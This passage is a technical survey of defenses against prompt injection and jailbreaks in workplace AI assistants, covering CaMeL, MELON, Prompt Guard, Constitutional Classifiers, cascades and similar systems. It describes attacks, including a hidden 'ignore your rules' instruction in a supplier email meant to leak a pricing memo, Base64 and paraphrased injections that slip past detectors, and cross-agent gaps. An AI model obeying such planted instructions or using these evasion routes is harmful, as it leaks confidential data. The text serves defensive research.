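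Catching paraphrases requires comparing meaning, usually with another LLM. FlowSeal, a system built by Shim and colleagues, labels each sensitive record with its owner, based on the record's source. When the assistant tries to write or share anything, code outside the model intercepts the call. Where needed, a separate LLM that doesn't see the attacker's conversation compares the proposed text with the protected records. The assistant can't skip this step, however the attacker frames the request.

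Across Shim and colleagues' tests of FlowSeal, between 0 and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked. The assistant completed 72.4% of its ordinary tasks, slightly fewer than the 75.9% completed under the best competing defense. FlowSeal still relies on an LLM to judge whether two texts convey the same thing. Its threat model also excludes prompt injection, so the results apply to an assistant talking to the wrong person and provide little evidence about one that has been hijacked.

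### Limiting the damage

A company can also limit what a hijacked agent can do, without trying to recognize the attack or the data. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack by design. Its injection classifier is probabilistic, while refusing to load any outside image is deterministic. But EchoLeak showed that a deterministic guarantee covers only the paths its designers thought of.

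The most familiar control of this kind is least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries doesn't need access to the folder of pricing memos. Microsoft's customers can put sensitivity labels on files and stop Copilot from summarizing the labeled ones, but someone has to apply the labels, and a wrongly labeled memo stays exposed.

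Fixed permissions are still loose, because an assistant that needs to send email for some tasks keeps that permission during tasks that don't require it. Progent, a research system, narrows permissions for each task. An LLM writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and ordinary code checks every call against those rules.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested Progent on part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of workplace and banking tasks with injections planted in the tool results. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent cut the share of attacked scenarios in which the agent carried out the injected goal from 25.8% to 4.2%. When they rewrote the injections to persuade the rule-writing LLM to allow the malicious call, the share was 2.6%, though they note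 that the rewritten attack may have been weak.

Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the protected runs needed about 15 times as many LLM calls per task. A better model's completion rate would probably fall less. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own products on this approach, so they deserve credit for publishing these numbers.

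OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT switches off or limits features that could carry data out, including live web access, images in replies, file downloads and the agent mode. ChatGPT can still browse, but only pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no request reaches an attacker's server. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the mode in February for companies and institutions, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

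The setting does not block prompt injections. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes OpenAI's warning that an injection in a stored page or uploaded file could still affect an answer. He approves of the design because it removes the element of the trifecta that is easiest to remove, without relying on another AI's judgment. He also concludes that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against someone determined to steal data.

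Lockdown Mode would disable most of what the assistant does for the purchasing department. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that the mode blocks live access to connected services and any changes to them, so the assistant could neither fetch the supplier's latest email nor answer it. An administrator can allow particular actions again, but allowing the assistant to send email would again give the attacker a way to get data out. OpenAI recommends the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

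ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode has also had at least one security flaw. Researchers at the security firm Check Point found a way to get chats out through previews in the desktop app, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes CaMeL, a system that tries to keep the useful actions and control which data reaches them. CaMeL starts from a 2023 idea of Willison's, which he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In that design, one LLM plans and has access to the tools but never reads untrusted content. A second LLM reads the untrusted content and has no tools.

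In CaMeL, the planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For "Answer the supplier's email about the delivery schedule", it might write something like this:

```
email = get_latest_email("supplier")
files = search_files("delivery schedule")
reply = ask_reader("Answer [email] using [files]")
send_email(recipient=email.sender, body=reply)
```

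An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It stores the email and the files as variables without showing them to the planning model, and `ask_reader` passes them to the second LLM. Hidden instructions in the email can influence the draft, but they can't add a line to the program, so they can't make it fetch the employee's other mail.

This separation isn't enough if the file search has turned up the pricing memo. The reading model then receives both the memo and the attacker's instructions, and it can put the ceiling price in the reply. The program runs as planned and sends the price to the supplier.

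CaMeL deals with this by tagging values. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and that the interpreter tracks which values derive from which others. Before every tool call, a policy written in Python checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call. If only purchasing staff may read the memo, a reply derived from it can't go to the supplier, even if the model has reworded the price enough to get past the data filters. But the interpreter would also block a harmless reply if the search had returned the memo and the model had ignored it.

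Somebody has to write these policies and keep them current. That worries Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades and says he struggles with such rules himself. CaMeL can instead ask the user to approve a doubtful call.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful, though how much depends on the model and the test. Its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections of the kind it defends against succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite these figures, add that it used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds, and suggests that reusing plans and using simpler parsers could halve the delay.

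A newer paper, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), reports worse results for CaMeL in a system where one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, so better planners seem to cope better. One reason for the loss is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before that output exists. The researchers ran CaMeL without data policies, so these figures exclude any further loss those policies might cause.

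They also found a gap between agents: each agent kept untrusted text away from its own planner, but could paste that text into its instructions to the next agent, whose planner then treated it as a trusted request. On a second benchmark with 949 attacked scenarios per model, injections succeeded in 12.9% of scenarios without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, and every remaining success came through this gap. Sending data between agents in a separate channel, which the next planner can't read, reduced the rate to zero.

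The separation fails for requests like "Do what Priya asks in her last email". The planning model can't write the program because the steps are in an email it isn't allowed to read. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this the deepest open problem in the field. CaMeL has the employee approve the action herself, which is reasonable for one email from the warehouse but much less so for forty a day.

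## Detectors that classify text

A guardrail's detector can pick out suspicious emails, so an employee who can't properly check forty a day could check just the two or three it flags. A detector's two basic measures are the detection rate, the share of real attacks it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts it flags. The detectors that are cheapest to run search for known phrases, while the most expensive have a large model reason about every message. A more expensive detector usually interprets meaning better, but it still can't use facts it wasn't given, such as who really sent an email.

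### Phrase and pattern rules

The simplest detector is a list of regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow some variation. A rule might match "ignore", then optionally "all" or "your", then "previous instructions", with any spacing or capitalization. Rules run almost instantly, and when one blocks a message, an engineer can see exactly which rule was responsible.

Rules match words, so they work when attackers use the expected ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the rules from prompt-shield, the author's own open-source detector, on 8,276 attacks from three academic benchmarks not used in its design. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of those in which the planted instruction had no such wording.

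On a separate set of prompts from the company deepset, the same rules had an F1 score of 0.033. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where R is the detection rate and P is precision, the share of flagged texts that are attacks. A score that low means the rules caught roughly 2 attacks in 100. A buyer who saw only the results on override attacks would badly overestimate this detector.

Looser matching helps somewhat. Munirathinam adapted a method for comparing genetic sequences to score how well a text lines up with known attack phrases, with partial credit for synonyms. This raised the F1 score on deepset's prompts to 0.378, but it also raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on 339 harmless prompts that use words common in attacks.

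### Similarity to known attacks

A detector can also compare meanings. An embedding model turns a whole text into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The detector stores the vectors of known attacks and measures how close a new text comes to them, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but for the two-entry vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

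*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu et al., 2026) scores each prompt by its similarity to the three nearest jailbreaks in a stored collection. The system, which also uses LLM checks, caught every jailbreak built on two well-known templates. It caught 70 to 77% of those from PAIR, a method that keeps rewriting a prompt until the target model complies. When the system started with an empty collection, it detected 3.3% of attacks. This rose to 80% after it had processed about 90 attack prompts and stored the ones it had missed. Similarity search depends heavily on what is in the collection, so a new kind of attack can get through until someone adds an example.

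A small classifier trained on the embeddings can instead learn what attacks have in common. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) represents each prompt as a vector x of 384 numbers. The simplest of its seven classifiers, logistic regression, computes z = w · x + b, where w and b come from training, and converts z into a probability of harm, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Reflex-Guard blocks the prompt if p is at least 0.25. The researchers report detecting 95.9% of harmful prompts, but catching one family of jailbreaks, which hides requests inside harmless-looking templates, required lowering the threshold to 0.03. A company can't know in advance which kind of attack is coming, so it would have to use the lower threshold all the time and accept more false alarms.

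Embeddings also handle encoded text badly. A harmful request written in Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, gets an embedding much like that of harmless text. Reflex-Guard therefore uses a pattern rule to find and decode Base64 first. The published rule matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, even the word "post", so a working version would need a stricter test.

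Long texts can also make attacks harder to detect. Reflex-Guard averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so one hostile sentence may barely change the embedding of a long email.

### Small encoder classifiers

An encoder classifier is a small neural network that reads a passage all at once and outputs a label instead of writing a reply. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and a detector from the security company Protect AI are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a family of encoders from Microsoft.

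Developers start with labeled examples. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the company mixed harmless web text and ordinary prompts with known jailbreaks and injections. It added injections it had generated itself and data from its attacks on earlier versions of the detector. A tokenizer splits each text into tokens, and the network turns them into two raw numbers, a for benign and b for malicious. The softmax function converts these into a score between 0 and 1:

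s = e^b / (e^a + e^b)

In training, a malicious example adds a penalty of −ln(s) and a harmless one adds −ln(1 − s). An attack that scores 0.9 adds only 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the network to lower the total penalty.

Meta added a penalty for extreme confidence about harmless training examples, which discourages the network from memorizing quirks of that data. It credits this change for most of the improvement over the first version. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the detection rate on Meta's private test of English jailbreaks rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Meta also changed the tokenizer, because extra spaces can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

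Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports that the detector was 99.93% accurate on the company's own evaluation data and 95.25% accurate on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on. The drop is mostly due to false alarms. In the second test, the detector caught 99.74% of the injections, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts. The company advises against using it on system prompts, where it produces false positives, probably because they also consist of instructions to a model.

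The two detectors also cover different attacks and languages. Protect AI's does not detect jailbreaks and works only in English. Prompt Guard 2 covers jailbreaks and injections, and Meta has tested it in eight languages. But it labels a text malicious only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped that label because the category was "too broad to be useful". Prompt Guard 2 is therefore not meant to catch an attacker's email that imitates a colleague and simply asks for the latest sales figures.

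### Scoring two emails

Prompt Guard 2 can process at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of text. Meta recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the pieces in parallel. The sample code on Protect AI's model card instead cuts the text off after 512 tokens, so a developer who copies it unchanged won't scan the rest of a long email.

Software that splits a text into pieces has to combine their scores. DragonHPC's tool for running Prompt Guard takes the highest score among the pieces, according to its documentation, *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard*. The network company F5 also makes the pieces overlap, according to F5's *Prompt Guard*, so an instruction that crosses a boundary is more likely to appear whole in one of them.

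Suppose the supplier sends a harmless 1,100-token email containing several pages of delivery terms. A second email is identical except for a hidden instruction in the middle telling the assistant to ignore its rules and include the pricing memo in its reply. The detector splits each email into three pieces that overlap by 64 tokens. All the scores in this table are invented.

| | Tokens 1–512 | Tokens 449–960 | Tokens 897–1,100 | Maximum | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
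|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless email | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Pass |
| Hostile email | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Block |

Averaging would give the hostile email a score of 0.34 and let it through, which is why the detector takes the maximum.

But taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely in long documents. If each piece has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a harmless document of n pieces has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of being flagged. For a 9,000-token contract split into about 20 pieces, that is 18%. Real errors are not fully independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a threshold chosen on short prompts can still be far too strict for contracts.

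F5's default threshold is 0.5, and its customers can change it or have the software tag suspicious prompts without rejecting them. A company can choose a sensible threshold by scoring a few thousand of its own harmless emails and counting the false alarms at each setting. Demonstration examples are too easy for this. In Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and an open command to ignore instructions scores 1.000, so almost any threshold would separate them.

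If the attacker rewrote the hidden instruction as a polite request for "the current price ceiling, so we can finalize the schedule", the middle piece might score 0.06 (also invented). The detector would pass the email, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag a lot of ordinary business mail.

### Guard models and LLM judges

A generative guard model is an LLM fine-tuned to write a verdict on a text. Developers can turn its output into a decision much as they do with an encoder's. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) has its model produce a single token and compares the raw scores the model gives to "safe" and "unsafe". The higher score determines the verdict, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard check text against fixed lists of harm categories.

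Guard models can use knowledge that a small encoder lacks. In Chang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4 caught every jailbreak encoded in Base64, while Prompt Guard caught none. A guard model can also learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject. Where possible, Oblakov and colleagues paired harmful training examples with harmless ones from the same field, for example illegal drugs with pharmacology.

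Larger guards aren't always better at detecting injections. Oblakov and colleagues ran 15 guards on the same English prompt injections. Qwen3Guard caught 73% with 0.6 billion parameters and 83% with either 4 or 8 billion, but the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 caught only 66%. One likely reason is that Llama Guard looks for harmful subjects, which many injections don't have. The researchers make a competing guard, and their test included no harmless texts, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

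Instead of training a detector, a developer can ask a general LLM, called an LLM judge, whether a text is an attack. A judge can use more context than the other detectors if the developer supplies it. With Priya's email, a judge that also had the employee's request and the proposed tool call could detect that the employee approved sending a delivery schedule but the assistant is about to send a pricing memo. Marco Buono's 2022 trick of addressing instructions to the detector can still work on judges, because they also read the attacker's text.

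*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compared three LLM judges with smaller classifiers fine-tuned for the task. One judge had only instructions, another reasoned step by step, and the third had 32 examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the judges, added fewer refusals and used less compute. The tests covered only requests about chemical weapons, a subject for which developers can easily generate training data.

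### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Developers train some detectors on examples generated from a written policy. Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues first write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. An LLM without safety training then writes example requests and answers for each category. The researchers use software to translate and rephrase the examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks, then fine-tune the classifiers on the results. To change the policy, they edit the constitution, generate new data and retrain the classifiers.

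One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the model's answer. The answer classifier updates its score after every token, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Users can therefore read a harmless answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a check at the end.

Sharma and colleagues describe two main systems, and the paper's best-known results are divided between them. About 183 active participants tested an early prototype, spending an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports succeeded, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it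 unusable as a product.

The later system used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test with no human attackers, jailbreaks succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the narrower subject probably explains part of the low refusal figure.

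Checking prompts and answers separately also leaves a gap, because an attacker can ask for an answer in coded language that looks harmless when read without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It cost about 50% more to run, because a larger classifier had to monitor every answer.

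All these classifiers look only for weapons content, so they would not flag an injected request for the pricing memo.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy each time it checks a text, so developers can change the policy without retraining the model. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule about posts on cheating and start using it the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight versions, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The model reasons about the developer's policy and the text before giving a conclusion. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a version that puts the policy in the system message and adds an instruction to end with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

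In OpenAI's hardest test, the model had to apply several policies to each text, and one wrong label made the whole answer wrong. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 46.3% accuracy for the larger model, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it was built on. OpenAI's internal version reached 52.2%. The company says a dedicated classifier can still do better when trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples, which fits Sharma and colleagues' results.

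OpenAI published no false positive rate or cost per check for gpt-oss-safeguard. It says that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform.

OpenAI also did not test the models as injection detectors, but one of its chat tests is relevant. In that test, a user message tried to make the model say a phrase that the system message prohibited. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the original gpt-oss model of that size. OpenAI does not recommend the safeguard models for chat, but a model judging a hostile email faces a similar conflict between the policy and the text. Developers who want to use gpt-oss-safeguard to detect injections should test whether the email can change the verdict.

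### Cascades

A cascade saves money by running a cheap detector on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one selects. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the foundational work on cascades to Viola and Jones, whose 2001 system for finding objects in images used a quick check to reject most negative examples.

If every message goes through a first check that uses compute c₁, and a share r goes on to a second check that uses c₂, the average compute per message is c₁ + r·c₂. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on every message.

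The drawback is that the second detector, which takes more compute, never checks an attack that the first one misses. If the first detector catches 90% of attacks, the cascade can't catch more than 90%, however good the second one is. Developers therefore set the first detector to flag a lot of harmless text, which does little harm because a flag leads only to another check.

OpenAI's cascade uses small classifiers to find messages about sensitive subjects such as biology and self-harm, which its reasoning model then reviews. Prompt injections aren't limited to particular subjects, so classifiers can't find them by subject in the same way.

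Chang and colleagues' system immediately blocks any prompt that closely matches a known jailbreak and sends everything else to an LLM for examination. The LLM may catch new attacks, but most real traffic is harmless and matches no known jailbreak, so nearly every message incurs the cost of an LLM check.

Anthropic's final version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity. The probe costs almost nothing, but only someone with access to those internals can use one. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

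| Design | Compute, with the older design as 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

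The two-stage design with the cheap classifier cost 5.4 times less than running the exchange classifier on everything. Cascading isn't responsible for all of the savings, because newer models and better engineering had already made the exchange classifier about three times cheaper.

The refusal rate improved less than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own figure for the older design is 0.073%.

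The security results are encouraging but rest on very few discoveries. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final version, so a second would have doubled the rate. A vulnerability counts as serious if a jailbreak gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. After about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody had found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight. Paid participants had also failed to find one against the two-stage design with the low-compute classifier, but expert attackers outside the bounty program succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools.

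### NeMo Guardrails and other frameworks

A company that uses several detectors needs software to run them and act on the results. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers write this logic in a small language called Colang. For the purchasing department, an invented rule might look like this:

```
define user ask about price limits
  "What is the most we would pay this supplier?"
  "What's our ceiling for the new contract?"

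define bot refuse price limits
  "I can't discuss our price limits."

define flow price limits
  user ask about price limits
  bot refuse price limits
```

The quoted questions are examples of an intent, a type of thing a user might want. According to *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), NeMo Guardrails embeds the user's prompt and finds the stored examples nearest to it. "How high can we go on this deal?" shares few words with either example, but its embedding should be close to both of theirs. The matching intent then triggers the flow, which tells the chatbot how to respond.

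This is a good way to keep a chatbot off particular subjects. Its accuracy depends on the stored examples. DeLuca and colleagues, who work on a rival system at IBM, also point out that developers have to keep the rules up to date. The price rule applies only to what the user says, so it would not stop an instruction hidden in the supplier's email.

IBM's OneShield runs its detectors in parallel. Some classify text, some extract items such as names and phone numbers, and others compare the text with confidential or copyrighted material. A separate policy component then decides whether to hide content or issue a warning. The user waits only as long as the slowest detector takes, but every detector runs on every message, so OneShield doesn't save compute as a cascade would.

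Combining methods helps most when they miss different attacks. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts pattern rules and a small classifier in front of a chatbot, ranks retrieved documents below the operator's instructions, and checks answers before users see them. Across three models, it cut the average share of attacks that succeeded from 71.4% to 11.3%, and each layer contributed. It also flagged 4.8% of harmless inputs.

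## Detectors that watch the model's behavior

A text classifier may not recognize an attack worded as a polite request for the latest price ceiling. But the attack can only do harm by changing what a model does, and a detector can look for that change. Some detectors give the suspect text to a separate model and observe how it responds. Others compare the assistant's next action with what the user asked for. Neither approach depends on a list of known phrases, but some of these methods need information that only the application or the model's provider has.

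### A test with a known answer

In known-answer detection, a guardrail tells a spare LLM to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore the text that follows, then appends the text to be checked, such as a supplier's email. If the email is harmless, the model should print the key. If the email contains an instruction, the model may follow that instead, so the guardrail treats a missing key as a sign of injection. An attacker who knows the method still can't include the key in the email, because the guardrail chooses it at random.

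An ordinary LLM isn't very good at this test. It may ignore the injection and print the key, which lets the attack through, or a harmless text may distract it from printing the key, which causes a false alarm. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that the basic method missed up to 21% of computer-optimized injections and, on some tasks, flagged up to 10% of clean texts. They fine-tuned the spare model to follow injected instructions more readily, which is safe because the model has no tools and only has to print a key.

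The training is a game between a simulated attacker and the detector. A program searches for wording that gets the application's model to carry out the injected task while the spare model still prints the key. The researchers then adjust the spare model so that it fails to print the key on those texts but still prints it on clean ones. The attacker searches again, against the improved detector, and the cycle repeats. This is a minimax problem, in which the defender tries to minimize a score that the attacker tries to maximize. The simulated attacker knows the key, which a real one would not.

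Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel with seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, using each both as the application's real task and as the attacker's. Combining these tasks with nine attack methods produced 35,700 contaminated texts. DataSentinel flagged almost no clean texts. It missed almost no injections from several of the attacks and at most 7% from the others.

Many of the texts were short, such as phone messages and single sentences. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, later ran DataSentinel on two sets of long documents, and it flagged nearly every clean one. It also missed 38% and 44% of the attacks in two existing collections. Three of these researchers had worked on DataSentinel, so they probably knew how to run it properly. Nasr and colleagues later broke the detector with adaptive attacks.

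The method also depends on the attacker planting a competing task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when the attacker wants the application to do its own task wrongly, such as by marking spam as genuine. Replacing Bob's address in the meeting notes would be similar, since the altered notes contain no instruction that the spare model could follow instead of its own.

A company selling filters can implement all of this without access to its customers' models, because it needs only the suspect text and a model of its own. Liu and colleagues considered such sellers and found that a detector trained against one application model still worked when the application used another. The main drawback is speed. In Zou and colleagues' tests, DataSentinel took about 0.75 seconds per text, compared with 0.01 seconds for Meta's Prompt Guard.

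### Reading a model's activations

PIShield, the detector Zou and colleagues were testing, works before the model writes anything. As an LLM processes a text, each layer produces a vector for every token. The last token's vector reflects the whole text because the model has processed all of it by then. Zou and colleagues found that, at certain layers, a flat boundary separates the last-token vectors of texts that contain an instruction from those of texts that don't.

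PIShield finds this boundary with logistic regression. The formula is the same as Reflex-Guard's, except that h, the last token's vector at the chosen layer, replaces the text embedding:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

PIShield flags a text if p reaches 0.5. Zou and colleagues trained it on 20,000 texts, half of them with an inserted instruction, and chose the layer that gave the highest accuracy on a held-out fifth of the data. The LLM stays unchanged. The method worked on several models trained to follow instructions but failed at every layer of a Llama model that wasn't, so the signal probably comes from that training.

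On average, PIShield flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks, taking 0.03 seconds per text. It also worked on the long documents where DataSentinel failed. But the clean texts were mostly reference passages, exam questions and stories, while business mail contains many requests. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions can cause false alarms. Priya's request for the delivery schedule is also an instruction, so a purchasing department could have a false alarm rate far above 0.5%.

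PIShield detects instructions in a text, whether or not the assistant would follow them. The detector in *The Agent Knew* (2026) instead checks the assistant's internal state for signs that it is following an injection. If the assistant has read an injection and ignored it, its later tool calls count as harmless. When the detector fires, the system tries to change the assistant's action by steering the model.

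On AgentDojo, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against OpenAI's gpt-oss from 28.5% to 17.5%, with little change in the share of tasks completed. With this method, a failed attack doesn't have to interrupt the user's work. But about half of the attacks that had worked before still worked, and 18 that had failed now succeeded.

PIShield can use the activations of any open model trained to follow instructions. Zou and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and suggest that a third party could do the same to protect an application built on a closed model. The third party would then be measuring how Llama processes the email, which may differ from how the customer's model processes it. The method in *The Agent Knew*, however, needs the activations of the assistant itself. Only the provider has those for a closed model, so a third party could sell this method only to customers who run open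 models.

### Running the agent again

An agent normally chooses its next step based on the user's request. If an injection has taken over, the next step depends mostly on the planted text, so the agent would do much the same whatever the user had asked. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects this by running the agent a second time without the request.

MELON checks an assistant's tool calls before they execute by running the same model again without the user's request. The second run receives everything the tools have returned so far, along with a prompt to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it. For example, an employee might ask for a summary of today's mail, which includes a message with instructions to forward a contract to an outside address. If the second run also tries to email that address, the employee's request probably wasn't the reason for the call,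 and MELON stops the assistant.

The masked run often reaches the injected task sooner because it has no other task. MELON therefore saves all the masked run's calls and compares each new call in the real run with all of them. It converts the calls into short descriptions, embeds these and flags any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes a simpler check for long texts such as emails. It shows the text to a model and treats any resulting tool call as a sign of injection. Zhu and colleagues had rejected a similar test because many injections trigger a call in the masked run but fail to divert the real one. Unlike MELON, which ends the whole run, the simpler method can ask the model to delete the part that triggered the call and then continue with the user's task.

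Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with three models, four standard attacks and 629 attacked scenarios per attack. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| | No defense | MELON | MELON, with the user's request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the injection succeeded, average of four attacks | 16.06% | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| The same, strongest attack only | 51.03% | 0.95% | 1.27% |
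| User tasks completed under the strongest attack | 54.05% | 32.91% | 52.46% |
| User tasks completed with no attack | 80.41% | 68.04% | 76.29% |

The result in the last column is the best because it keeps nearly all the protection and most of the agent's usefulness. Nasr and colleagues later broke MELON too, with attacks that adapted to it.

MELON on its own raised false alarms on nine of the 97 clean tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that following such instructions is a security risk, so the alarms shouldn't count as errors. The risk is real, since someone could alter the web page. But the user asked for this, and a guardrail that always prevents it removes a useful feature.

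MELON compares only tool calls, so most of the attacks it misses work through the text of the agent's reply. Of 66 successful attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined, 73% achieved their goal this way, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in Copilot's answer, so MELON would probably have missed it.

The paper's title calls the defense provable, but the proof covers an extended version that averages many masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt. If clean actions have an average similarity of μ to the masked ones and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm over n runs is at most e^(−2n(θ−μ)²). With n = 100, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, the bound is e^(−8), or about 0.0003 (the paper gives 0.00018). The bound assumes the runs make independent errors, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text every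 time. A hundred extra runs per step would also be far too expensive for most companies.

*AttriGuard* (2026) uses a second run in the opposite way, as a baseline for safe behavior. An LLM judge allows a call if it resembles one from this "shadow" run or is clearly a logical step toward the user's goal. In one example, the judge blocks a call because the agent tries to open a different website from the one the user requested.

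MELON needs no training and no access to the model's internals, so an outside company could sell it. But the customer would have to build the seller's code into the agent, because that code has to read the tool results and the proposed calls, run the model again and stop the agent before a call executes. A filter that receives one piece of text at a time can't do any of this. The extra run roughly doubles the bill for model calls, but it can happen in parallel, so it adds little delay.

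### Checking actions against the request

An LLM judge can also compare an action with the user's request without a second run. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, part of the documentation for the company's guardrail library, describes a check that runs before each tool call and again on the result. The judge receives the user's goal and the proposed call and returns its confidence, from 0 to 1, that they don't match. The developer sets the threshold, which is 0.7 in the sample configuration.

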